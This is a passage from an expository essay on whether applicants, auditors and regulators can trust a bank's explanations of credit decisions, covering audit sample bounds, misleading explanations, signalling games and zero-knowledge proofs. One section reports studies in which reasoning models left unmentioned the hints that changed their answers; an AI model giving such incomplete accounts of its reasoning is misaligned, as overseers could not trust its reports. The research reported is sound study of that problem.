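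If the bank in fact approves 20 of every 100 such people, the local loss is 0.2. The auditor sets a threshold γ for what counts as a bad explanation, then tries to estimate what fraction of the bank's explanations are bad. She has a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each received.

To judge one explanation, she needs other people in its region. The locality, λ, is the probability that a random applicant falls inside the smallest region the bank uses, so a sample of n people will include about nλ from that region. If λ is one in 10,000, then 10,000 letters will include roughly one person from the region, which is too few to tell whether the rule holds for everyone there or for only four fifths of them.

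Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. Their lower bound applies to every possible auditing procedure and almost any population of applicants. For each one, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ that will make the procedure give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than about

c / (ε λ^(1 − c′ε)),

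where ε is the larger of two error tolerances and c and c′ are constants. Their upper bound comes from a procedure that splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. It succeeds with a sample of about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two tolerances. As the tolerances shrink, both bounds depend on λ in nearly the same way, so regions half the size require about twice the data.

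In the worst case, an auditor can't get round this by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions with one or two people in each. The proof of the lower bound constructs models for which a few people in a region provide no information about whether the explanations are good or bad.

The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres that almost touch. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere must be a linear rule that holds within a ball around that point. Because the spheres curve, a linear rule fits only if the ball is so small that it contains hardly any data. With d features, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is one point in 81 for 5 features, one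 in 19,683 for 10, and about one in 1.2 billion for 20.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, but they prove less than this. Their lower bound describes the worst model for a given auditor, and they designed the spheres to defeat linear rules. They argue that explanations of image classifiers also have tiny regions, but they do not measure those regions. They also accept that Anchors, a method that gives box-shaped regions and tries to make them large, can produce auditable explanations for tables with few columns. Many lenders' data look more like these tables than like images. If the bank really used a linear scorecard, one linear rule would be correct for every applicant, so the region could be the whole population and the explanation would be easy to check.

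The result also depends on the auditor having to use the sample she is given. A regulator that could submit its own files could put as many as it liked inside the applicant's region. The bounds do not cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation specifies neither a region nor a rule. The applicant therefore has even less to check a SHAP letter against.

In other ways, real receivers are worse off than the auditor in the theorems. A letter based on LIME does not normally state the region its explanation covers, and SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in a policy letter that people who receive credit explanations rarely see the settings behind them. The charity would also have trouble finding out whether the bank approves people who fit the rule in a refusal letter, because it would need to hear from approved applicants, who have little reason to contact it.

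### Accurate predictions for the wrong reason

Even if the charity collected enough data and found that the explanations matched the decisions almost perfectly, the explanations could still hide the real reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. A model that uses one and an explanation that cites the other will agree on every case. For example, if all the bank's minority applicants shopped at one chain of stores and no other applicants did, the rule "we refuse people who shop there" would predict every refusal, even if the model looked only at ethnicity.

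Correlations in real data are weaker, but they can be strong enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each person. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted.

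They wrote three explanations of this model as short sets of if-then rules, which agreed with it on between 97.3% and 98.9% of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
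| The model itself | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the features they wanted | left out | included | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani calculate that the last explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. They had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' comments suggest they looked mainly for race and gender, and trusted the model if neither appeared.

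Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the explanations that mentioned race and gender and those that did not is much harder to attribute to chance. The students also had no particular reason to distrust the person giving the explanation. An applicant who already believes that the bank discriminates may be harder to reassure, though a judge or journalist reading the same letter might respond much as the students did.

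The remaining six students could explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and the software gave them honest answers. Only one of them trusted the model. Six students are too few to establish much, but the result fits the rest of the study.

Lakkaraju and Bastani generated their misleading rules with a purpose-built program. A provider can also get misleading results from the standard methods, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their models decided purely by race or gender, but the methods produced harmless-looking explanations for them.

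### When a language model gives its own reasons

A bank could also have a language model assess applications and write out its reasoning before it decides. The written reasoning can leave out what influenced the decision, and researchers have measured how often this happens. It still looks more trustworthy than a score from a separate program, because it comes from the system that made the decision.

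In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint present, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that led the model to it.

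*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, used something close to incoherent pairs. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked separately with the two swapped. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions or no to both, and gave plausible but conflicting reasons. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This is compatible with the 25% in the other study, because a model can answer consistently when the two things are swapped and still fail to mention a hint.

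Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Even if the rates improved, a tester using this method would learn only about the influences she thought to vary. Chen and colleagues knew what had changed the answer because they had added it themselves. Someone who reads a single piece of reasoning can't compare the answers given with and without an influence.

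### Does an examiner with access still need explanations?

Le Merrer and Trédan found their incoherent pairs without looking at any explanations, which suggests that explanations may be useless between adversaries. An examiner who cannot query the system cannot check them, and one who can query it does not need them, because they can test for discrimination directly. The bouncer problem shows something close to the first point. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives reasons to doubt the second, at least when the explanations are honest.

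They consider an auditor who wants to know whether one feature, such as sex or postcode, ever changes a model's decision. She knows what type of model it is, and can submit any file and get back a decision and an explanation. Without using the explanations, she can test random pairs of files that differ only in that feature until she finds a pair with different decisions. If one pair in a thousand gets different decisions, she should expect to test about a thousand pairs.

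An auditor can tell from one honest counterfactual whether a linear model uses a feature. Suppose the earlier score, with weights of 2 for income in thousands of pounds and 3 for the neighbourhood rating, has a cut-off of 101. The applicant, with £30,000 and a rating of 5, has 75 points. The nearest acceptable file, measured in a straight line, has an income of £34,000 and a rating of 11, which gives 68 + 33 = 101. The changes of 4 and 6 are in the same ratio as the weights, because the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. If the model had ignored the neighbourhood, the rating would have stayed at 5. By contrast, learning the weights from decisions alone takes a number of queries that grows with the number of features.

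The auditor's one-query test depends on how the bank measures distance. If the bank instead added up the changes in each feature, as Wachter and colleagues prefer, the nearest acceptable file would raise only the neighbourhood rating, since each step there earns more points. The counterfactual would not mention income, although income also affects the score, so her test would no longer work.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that a file takes through the tree as its explanation. If the path contains the feature the auditor is checking for, she knows that the tree uses it. Otherwise, she changes one of the values on the path so that the next file goes down a different branch. On a dataset of credit card customers, she needed an average of 17 queries to discover that a tree nine levels deep used the customer's sex, compared with 176 for random testing. With a tree of 15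 levels, the averages were 54 and 905. The advantage was smaller on a dataset of forest types, where random testing needed between 9 and 17 queries and testing with the paths needed 2.

Other honest explanations may help less. An anchor describes a box around a file, within which the decision stays the same. The box can be accurate but so badly placed that the auditor learns no more from it than from the decision. Anchors saved queries in experiments with more typical boxes. On a dataset of people's incomes, the auditor learned the model more accurately with anchors than without them, using fewer than half as many queries.

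These savings assume that the bank's explanations are true. If it returns correct decisions with false explanations, the auditor can check only some of what it says. She can submit a counterfactual as a new file and see whether the model accepts it. Confirming that no closer file would have been accepted is much harder, and for some types of model it is computationally intractable. To check an anchor, she can sample files from inside the box and count how many get the stated decision, but the number of samples she needs grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the error she is willing to accept. Random testing for discrimination needs a number of samples that grows only as 1/Δ, where Δ is now the share of pairs that reveal discrimination.

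Checking an explanation can take far more data than testing for discrimination directly. Under the standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use, it takes about 26,500 files to be 99% sure of measuring one anchor's accuracy to within a percentage point. If one pair in a hundred reveals discrimination, testing 459 random pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

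The redundancy argument holds when explanations are used as evidence, but an auditor can also use them to choose what to test. If a path through the tree suggests that a change of job would send a file down a different branch, she can make that change and see what the model decides. She bases her verdict only on the model's decisions, so a false explanation wastes some of her queries but cannot make her accuse a fair bank. It could still lead her away from the branch where the discrimination is, so she should use some of her queries to test random pairs.

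Even this approach works only if the bank answers the auditor with the same model it uses on its customers. If the bank answers every query from a different model and gives matching explanations, the auditor sees a consistent and possibly fair system, and no number of queries will reveal the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the bank could hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries instead.

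## What a sceptical listener can infer from an interested speaker

An applicant who cannot test the bank's model still knows that the bank wrote the letter and what it hopes she will do. How much she can learn from the letter depends on what the bank would have written if the truth had been different. Since around 1980, economists have studied this problem as a game between a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who has to act on what she hears.

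Frechette (2017) sorts the standard models by whether the listener can verify the message and whether the speaker can commit in advance to a way of reporting. In cheap talk, neither is possible. In verifiable disclosure, the listener can check whatever the speaker reveals, but the speaker decides what to reveal after seeing the facts. In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker chooses a test and has to report the result, whatever it is. In all three models, the listener is rational and knows what the speaker wants.

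### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who can send any message, true or false, without penalty to a listener whose action affects them both. They found that the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The listener learns more when the two have more similar preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but corrected them and confirmed the theorem.

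*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives a simple version in which b measures how far the two sides disagree. Suppose a regulator must decide how much freedom to give the bank's new model, from 0 (withdraw it) to 1 (leave it alone). The right amount, t, depends on internal tests that only the bank has seen, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly t. The bank wants t + b, with b = 0.1, because it would like some extra freedom but would lose money if a bad model ran without supervision. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the amount that side wants.

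Exact reports would not work, because a bank with t = 0.2 would report 0.3 if the regulator believed its reports. The regulator would start subtracting 0.1, the bank would add more to compensate, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

Two vague messages can work, however. Say that the bank reports "poor" results when t is below some cut-off c, and "good" results otherwise. The regulator responds by granting the midpoint of the range, which is c/2 after "poor" and (1 + c)/2 after "good". A bank exactly at the cut-off must find the two equally attractive, so the amount it wants has to lie halfway between them:

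c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the regulator grants 0.15 or 0.65. A bank with t = 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits to poor results. It would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too big. The bank's message reduces the regulator's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

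If b is 0.25 or more, the cut-off falls to zero or below and the bank cannot convey anything. If b is smaller, more messages can work, but each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. This allows at most three messages when b is 0.05 and seven when b is 0.01. More flattering messages cover wider ranges, so they are less precise.

The applicant is in a worse position than the regulator. She is deciding whether to sue, and the bank wants her to drop the case whether or not it discriminated. Sobel says cheap talk can carry information only if speakers who know different facts want the listener to do different things. Otherwise they all send whichever message works best. He also notes that the two sides need some common interest, a condition that "naively" rules out communication with enemies. A fair bank and the applicant share an interest, since both would lose money on a hopeless lawsuit.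 But a discriminating bank would send the same reassurance as a fair one, so the message is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1) and should not change her belief.

Lipnowski and Ravid study experts whose preferences do not depend on the facts, such as salespeople who push whatever pays the highest commission. Such an expert will send different messages only if they serve him equally well, since otherwise he would always send the better one. The applicant can therefore believe the bank on matters where it has nothing at stake. If she asks whether her income or her credit history hurt her more, and neither answer would make her more likely to sue, the bank has no reason to lie. Its advice on how to qualify next time may be honest even though its denial of discrimination gives her no evidence either way.

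An explanation stops being cheap talk when a false one costs the bank more than a true one, for example through a fine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this case, which falls between being able to lie without penalty and being unable to lie at all.

### When silence gives the speaker away

The listener does much better if she can check what the speaker says. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants to sell as much as possible. He can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can try the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything relevant if the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

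Suppose there are five banks, and swapping the applicant's ethnicity changes the decision in 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of files respectively. Each bank knows its own rate and can publish a certified figure or keep quiet. Customers know the five rates but not which bank has which, and prefer banks with lower rates. Full secrecy then collapses in steps:

- If every bank is silent, customers assume the average of 2% for each. The banks at 0% and 1% look better if they publish, so they do.
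- Silence now means 2%, 3% or 4%, with an average of 3%. The bank at 2% publishes.
- Silence now means 3% or 4%, with an average of 3.5%. The bank at 3% publishes.
- Only the bank at 4% is left, and customers can work out its rate from its silence.

The banks disclose without being ordered to, because customers assume the worst about any bank that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. If customers instead assumed that a silent bank was average, the two worst banks could hide their condition by saying nothing.

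Sobel notes that full disclosure follows if each speaker can prove that he is at least as good as he really is, but not if he can prove only that he is no better. A file of complaints upheld against the bank shows that the bank is no better than those complaints indicate. The applicant needs evidence that the bank is no worse, which a SHAP plot of her own refusal does not provide.

Milgrom also acknowledges that his result relies on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." The applicant can verify a certificate the bank shows her, but she cannot see the bank's unpublished tests. Milgrom suggests modelling this gap as uncertainty about how many facts the salesman has, but he does not pursue the idea.

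The five banks show what happens in that case. Suppose each bank has only a 50% chance of having measured its rate, and customers cannot tell an untested bank from one that is hiding a result. An untested bank has an average rate of 2%. If tested banks at 3% and 4% keep quiet, the average rate among silent banks is

(0.5 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% + 0.1 × 4%) / 0.7 ≈ 2.4%.

The bank at 2% still gains by publishing, but those at 3% and 4% do better by hiding among the untested banks, so unravelling stops with the worst results still secret. If customers knew that 90% of banks had run the test, only a bank at 4% would hide, and customers would estimate that silent banks averaged about 3.3%. Requiring every bank to run the test would therefore make silence much more informative, even if banks did not have to publish the result.

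The harm from publishing, such as the loss of trade secrets, can also stop the process. In the case where every bank has tested, suppose that publishing hurts a bank as much as a rate 1.2 percentage points higher would. The bank at 0% publishes first, because customers would otherwise assume its rate was 2%. Customers then assume 2.5% for a silent bank, so the bank at 1% also publishes. They now assume 3% for the remaining banks, but the bank at 2% would improve its reputation by only one point, which is less than the harm from publishing. It stays silent along with the two worse banks, so an applicant who assumed the worst about every silent bank would judge it unfairly.

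Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. If she can take in k facts out of N, the salesman shows her the k most favourable. A sceptical buyer then assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the worst one she has seen. Suppose a bank has compared approval rates across ten pairs of groups and presents three comparisons, with gaps of 1, 1 and 2 percentage points. A reader should assume that each of the other seven gaps is at least 2 points. As with the best of ten explanations, she can infer this only if she knows there were ten, which the bank has no reason to tell her.

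### Choosing the test instead of the answer

A speaker who cannot hide any results may still be able to choose which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. The prosecutor can design the investigation however he likes, including the choice of forensic tests and witnesses, but the law requires him to report its full outcome.

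Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's decision |
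|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. If the result pointed to guilt for any more innocent defendants, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor thus gets 60 convictions without making a false statement, even though the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

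The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted every defendant, she would have been right about 70 of them. She now convicts 30 defendants correctly and 30 wrongly, so she is still right about 70. A listener can therefore receive only true reports, understand them perfectly, and be no better off than if she had ignored them.

The same arithmetic applies if a regulator thinks that a bank's model has a 30% chance of being fair and will close the case at 50% confidence. The bank would like a test that every fair model passes and some discriminating models pass too. The share of cases it can get closed is at most the regulator's starting belief divided by the confidence she requires:

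| Confidence required | Highest share of cases closed | Share of discriminating models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 32% | 2% |

Under a stricter standard, the bank gains little from designing the test, because a perfect test would already get 30% of cases closed.

The regulator could also defend herself by increasing supervision gradually as her suspicion grows, instead of opening or closing a case. The bank would then have less reason to shape the evidence. The prosecutor benefits from choosing the test because the judge's decision flips at a threshold, where a little more suspicion can change the verdict. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, the listener adjusts her action in proportion to what she believes, and the speaker's payoff rises in proportion to the action. The speaker then gains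 nothing from choosing the test, because the listener's beliefs after any test must average out to the belief she started with.

A speaker also gains nothing if the two sides have exactly opposite interests. Useful information would make the listener better off on average and the speaker worse off, so the speaker would prefer no test at all. The interests in a loan dispute are not exactly opposite, because both sides can lose money on legal fees.

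A bank choosing an explanation method is like the prosecutor designing an investigation, because it decides what to measure and then reports the result truthfully. The match would be closest if a rule let the bank pick its method in advance but made it publish every result. The bank could then choose a test that changes the applicant's ethnicity but not her postcode. A fair model would pass, but so would a model that discriminated only by postcode. If three sevenths of discriminating models were of this second kind, the test would be equivalent to the prosecutor's ideal investigation.

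The model fits ordinary refusal letters less well. The prosecutor must report whatever he finds, but a bank can usually look at the results first and send only the ones it likes. The prosecutor can also fine-tune his error rates, while the bank has to work with existing explanation methods. The most important difference for the applicant is that the judge knows how often an innocent defendant fails the test. An applicant rarely knows how often a discriminating model would yield a harmless explanation, so she cannot work out how much to discount the one she receives.

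### Setting the rule before the speaker speaks

So far the speaker has moved first. More outcomes become possible if the listener can commit to a decision rule before she hears anything (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out which rule she should choose when the speaker always wants her to say yes, she can check only part of his case, and she cannot punish him for lying.

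In their first example, the case has two parts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The listener should say yes if the values add up to at least 1, but she has time to check only one. Suppose a regulator wants to approve a bank whose fairness scores for mortgages and car loans average at least one half. She could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
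|---|---|
| Check mortgages and approve a score of at least 1/2 | 1 in 4 |
| Let the bank choose the product and approve a score of at least 1/2 | 1 in 4 |
| Let the bank choose the product and approve a score of at least 2/3 | 1 in 6 |

Letting the bank choose is useful because the bank knows where its strongest evidence is. But the regulator has to raise the standard to allow for that choice, since a bank with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 would show her the 0.6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule produces fewer mistakes than the third.

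A listener can sometimes judge a claim more accurately by choosing at random what to check. Suppose a bank may have passed or failed a fairness test on each of three products, with every combination equally likely, and the regulator wants to approve it if it passed at least two. She asks it to name two products that passed, then tosses a coin to decide which one to check. A bank that deserves approval always gets it, and one with no passes is always rejected. A bank with one pass names that product and lies about another, and the check exposes the lie half the time. On average, the regulator makes a mistake in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 under the best rule that does not use chance.

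Another of their examples is especially relevant to discrimination because the speaker claims that two values are equal. Suppose the bank charges one of four interest rates and claims that it would offer the applicant the same rate if she were white. All 16 combinations of the two rates are equally likely beforehand. If the regulator can look up only one of the rates, she can do no better than reject every such claim without looking, which is the wrong decision in the 4 cases where the rates are equal. Whichever rate she looked up would be compatible with equal treatment, and a bank that treats people differently could claim that the other rate was the same. A refusal letter likewise shows the applicant only one of the two decisions she would need to compare.

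Glazer and Rubinstein show that, for any claim with two parts, the best rule needs at most a fair coin and errs no more than a third of the time. A rule might still fail if the listener abandoned it after hearing the speaker's claim, but they prove that the speaker has a best response to the rule that gives the listener no reason to abandon it. They add that she might also keep to it to protect her reputation.

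### What a reputation can guarantee

The speaker may have a reputation to protect as well. Suppose a regulator who believes the bank lets it avoid intrusive inspections, which is worth v to the bank every year. By lying once, the bank would gain g. The regulator discovers the lie with probability p, and if she does, she never believes the bank again. The discount factor, δ, is the value to the bank today of £1 next year. A discovered lie costs the bank all its future benefits:

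δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ).

The bank loses this only if the regulator discovers the lie, so honesty is worthwhile when

g ≤ pδv / (1 − δ).

The same condition determines whether the bank would gain by lying every year. With v = £1 million and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is £9 million times the chance of discovery:

| Chance of discovery | Largest gain from a lie that the bank would forgo |
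|---|---|
| 100% | £9,000,000 |
| 50% | £4,500,000 |
| 10% | £900,000 |
| 1% | £90,000 |

If hiding discrimination would save the bank £3 million in settlements, concern for its reputation will keep it honest only if the regulator has at least a one in three chance of finding out. False explanations are rarely that easy to detect. So a bank that highly values its relationship with the regulator may still lie about why it refused a loan, but tell the truth about things she can look up, such as its capital or the number of loans it made.

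The bank also has to care about the future. If it expects a takeover, or if the manager who signs the letters plans to leave, δ might be only 0.5. The right-hand side then falls to £1 million times p, and even certain discovery would not deter the £3 million lie.

Sending many false letters weakens the incentive to tell the truth further, because the bank can lose its reputation only once. Suppose it sends 100 false letters, each with an independent 1% chance of discovery. The regulator then has a 63% chance of discovering at least one. With δ back at 0.9, the expected loss is about £5.7 million, or £57,000 per letter, compared with £90,000 for a single false letter.

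Mistaken accusations do damage too. Because explanation methods often disagree, a regulator might take an honest explanation for a lie. Let f be the chance of this in a given year. An honest bank can now expect to lose its reputation eventually, which gives it less to protect, and the condition becomes

g ≤ (p − f)δv / [1 − δ(1 − f)].

With a 50% chance of discovering a lie and no false alarms, concern for its reputation deters the bank from lying for gains of up to £4.5 million. A 10% false alarm rate reduces this to about £1.9 million. The regulator cannot make up for weak evidence simply by being quicker to accuse the bank, because that also raises the false alarm rate.

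An individual applicant can hurt the bank's reputation only if other people hear about the bank's lie, for instance through a newspaper. If the bank's reputation is worth too little to deter lying, fines can increase the bank's loss from being caught.

### The receiver who gains by remaining unconvinced

In the models so far, the listener wants to get the answer right, but some listeners gain by rejecting good evidence. A rival lender may want the regulator to keep the bank's model off the market, and an applicant who privately concludes that the bank was fair may still hope for a settlement. Milgrom notes that his sales game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and so the salesman says nothing useful. He dismisses it as unnatural because the buyer would be throwing away information that could help her, but that reason doesn't apply to listeners who gain by rejecting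 the evidence.

The strategic applicant, unlike someone certain that the bank discriminates, may change her mind without admitting it. When she says "I am not convinced," she is now the one engaging in cheap talk, since she would say it whatever she believed. The bank can't tell whether its evidence was inadequate or she is bargaining. If it expects the same reply to any evidence, it has no reason to pay for an audit, and applicants with sincere doubts won't get one either.

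An acceptance test can prevent this if both sides agree to it before they know the result. They would specify which files to check, which fields to change, how many different decisions would count as proof, and what each side must do afterwards. The applicant drops her claim if the bank passes, and the bank pays her if it fails. She can then no longer ask for another test after the bank passes, and the bank can no longer propose a different explanation method after it fails.

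Whether she agrees to a test depends on what she expects it to find. Suppose the test catches 95% of discriminating banks and never fails a fair one. She would get £20,000 if the bank failed, but could get a £4,000 settlement by refusing every test. If she thinks the bank is 50% likely to have discriminated, the test is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × £20,000 = £9,500 to her, and she should accept it. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, the test is worth £1,900, and she would rather keep saying she is not convinced. Her refusal of a good test is therefore some evidence that she doubts her own case, though she may instead think the test is too weak or be unable to afford the risk.

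The bank and the applicant are likely to disagree about what a good test is. The bank would propose changing her ethnicity but not her postcode. She might demand equal approval rates for every ethnic group, which even a model that ignored ethnicity and postcode could fail if the groups had different incomes. If neither gives way, a third party has to choose the test and decide whether the bank has passed. The third party needs the power to enforce the decision on both sides and must not profit from either result. The bank then has to convince only the third party, and the applicant gains nothing by pretending to be unconvinced.

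## Proving a claim without handing over the system

To decide whether the bank passed a fairness test, a third party normally needs access to the model. Even an honest bank may refuse access because a rival or a fraudster could use what leaks out, which is also why it dislikes giving detailed explanations. Cryptographers have found ways to prove a claim about a secret without revealing it, and researchers now use these methods to prove claims about machine learning models and their explanations.

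### What an explanation gives away

Some explanations reveal the model almost at once. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied gradient explanations, which show how fast the score changes as each input rises. The bank's score was 2 points for every £1,000 of income plus 3 for every step on the neighbourhood rating. A gradient explanation consists of those two numbers, so a rival who obtains one has the formula and only needs to find the cut-off. Milli and colleagues also prove that around h log h gradient queries are enough to reconstruct a neural network with one layer of h hidden units, however many inputs it has. A rival who saw only the network's scores would need about d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs.

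A refusal letter that lists four reasons reveals much less about the system than a gradient does, and one applicant gets only one letter. The danger comes from people who can collect many explanations, such as a competitor or a broker who files applications for hundreds of clients.

Applicants can also adapt to a rule without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose a lender's model rates applicants with few credit cards as safer. Out of 100 applicants with many cards, 20 would default, compared with 5 out of 100 with few. If half of the first group learn the rule and close some cards, the group with few cards grows to 150 people, 15 of whom will default. The default rate among applicants who look safe rises from 5% to 10%, and the lender will probably charge all of them more to cover the loss.

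Companies therefore have a real interest in keeping their models confidential, but confidentiality also makes cheating easy. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a company with a secret model can use one model to make decisions and another to explain them, swap models for particular customers, or change the model after an audit. Honest and dishonest banks would both say that their model is confidential, so the claim doesn't help an applicant tell them apart.

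### Fixing a model without showing it

A commitment is a cryptographic record that fixes a model or value without revealing it. A bank, for example, can feed its model's weights and a long random number into a public function that outputs a short string. It publishes the string and keeps the weights and the random number secret. The string must be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, meaning that the bank cannot find other weights that produce the same string.

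The random number matters most when there are few possible models. If the score had two whole-number weights between 0 and 99, a rival could run all 10,000 combinations through the function and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit number mixed in, the rival would also have to guess that number, and it has too many possible values to try.

The bank could later publish the weights and the random number, and anyone could confirm that they produce the string. But that would reveal the weights, so the bank instead keeps the commitment closed and proves statements about its contents.

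### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a proof that a statement about secret data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. A standard illustration uses two cards and a colour-blind person. The bank claims that one card is red and the other green. The applicant, who cannot tell the colours apart, holds the cards behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks the bank whether she swapped them. They repeat this many times. The game has the three properties that cryptographers require:

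- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the proof succeeds. The bank can see the colours, so it always answers correctly.
- **Soundness:** a false claim passes only with a small, known probability. If the cards are the same colour, the bank has to guess, and it will survive 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.
- **Zero knowledge:** the applicant learns only that the claim is true. She knew the right answer to each question before she asked it, so she could have written out the whole conversation by herself. She still does not know which card is red.

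The formal definition of zero knowledge follows the same idea. It requires that someone without the secret be able to produce a record that the verifier cannot tell from the record of a real proof.

A judge who read a transcript of the card game would have no reason to believe it, since the two players could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. Many proof systems for machine learning avoid this by producing a single file that anyone can check. They replace the coin tosses with numbers computed from what the bank has already committed to, so the bank cannot choose them.

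To prove that a computation was correct, these systems translate it into polynomials and rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. Say that the bank claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 1. The right answer is x² + 3x + 2, and the two agree only at x = 1. A verifier who tries one of 101 values at random will miss the error with a probability of 1 in 101. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, a system for proving that a model is fair, use about 2¹²⁸ possible values. Even for polynomials with a degree of about a million (2²⁰), a single check would miss a false claim with a probability of only

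2²⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³².

Soundness also depends on assumptions that a suspicious applicant might question. It holds only against a cheat with limited computing power. Some systems, including ExpProof, need public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use parameters that more than 75 parties generated together, which are safe if at least one party was honest. They note that other systems need no such setup.

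### Proving that the bank ran LIME correctly

Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof in response to the argument by Bordt and colleagues that post-hoc explanations fail between adversaries. It is meant to guarantee that the bank uses one model for every customer, uses the same model to decide and to explain, and runs LIME as announced. The exchange has three stages:

| Stage | Who sends what | What the other side learns |
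|---|---|---|
| Before any applications | The bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a random number | The bank cannot change either of them later |
| Application | The applicant sends her file and a random number of her own | The bank learns what is in her file |
| Answer | The bank sends its decision, a LIME explanation and a proof | The applicant learns the decision and the explanation, and that both came from the committed model |

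The design of the network is public, but its weights are not. The bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.

The two random numbers stop the bank from rerunning LIME until it likes the result. ExpProof uses their sum to generate the variants of the applicant's file. The bank fixes its number before it sees hers, and she chooses hers without knowing the bank's, so neither side can control which variants are generated.

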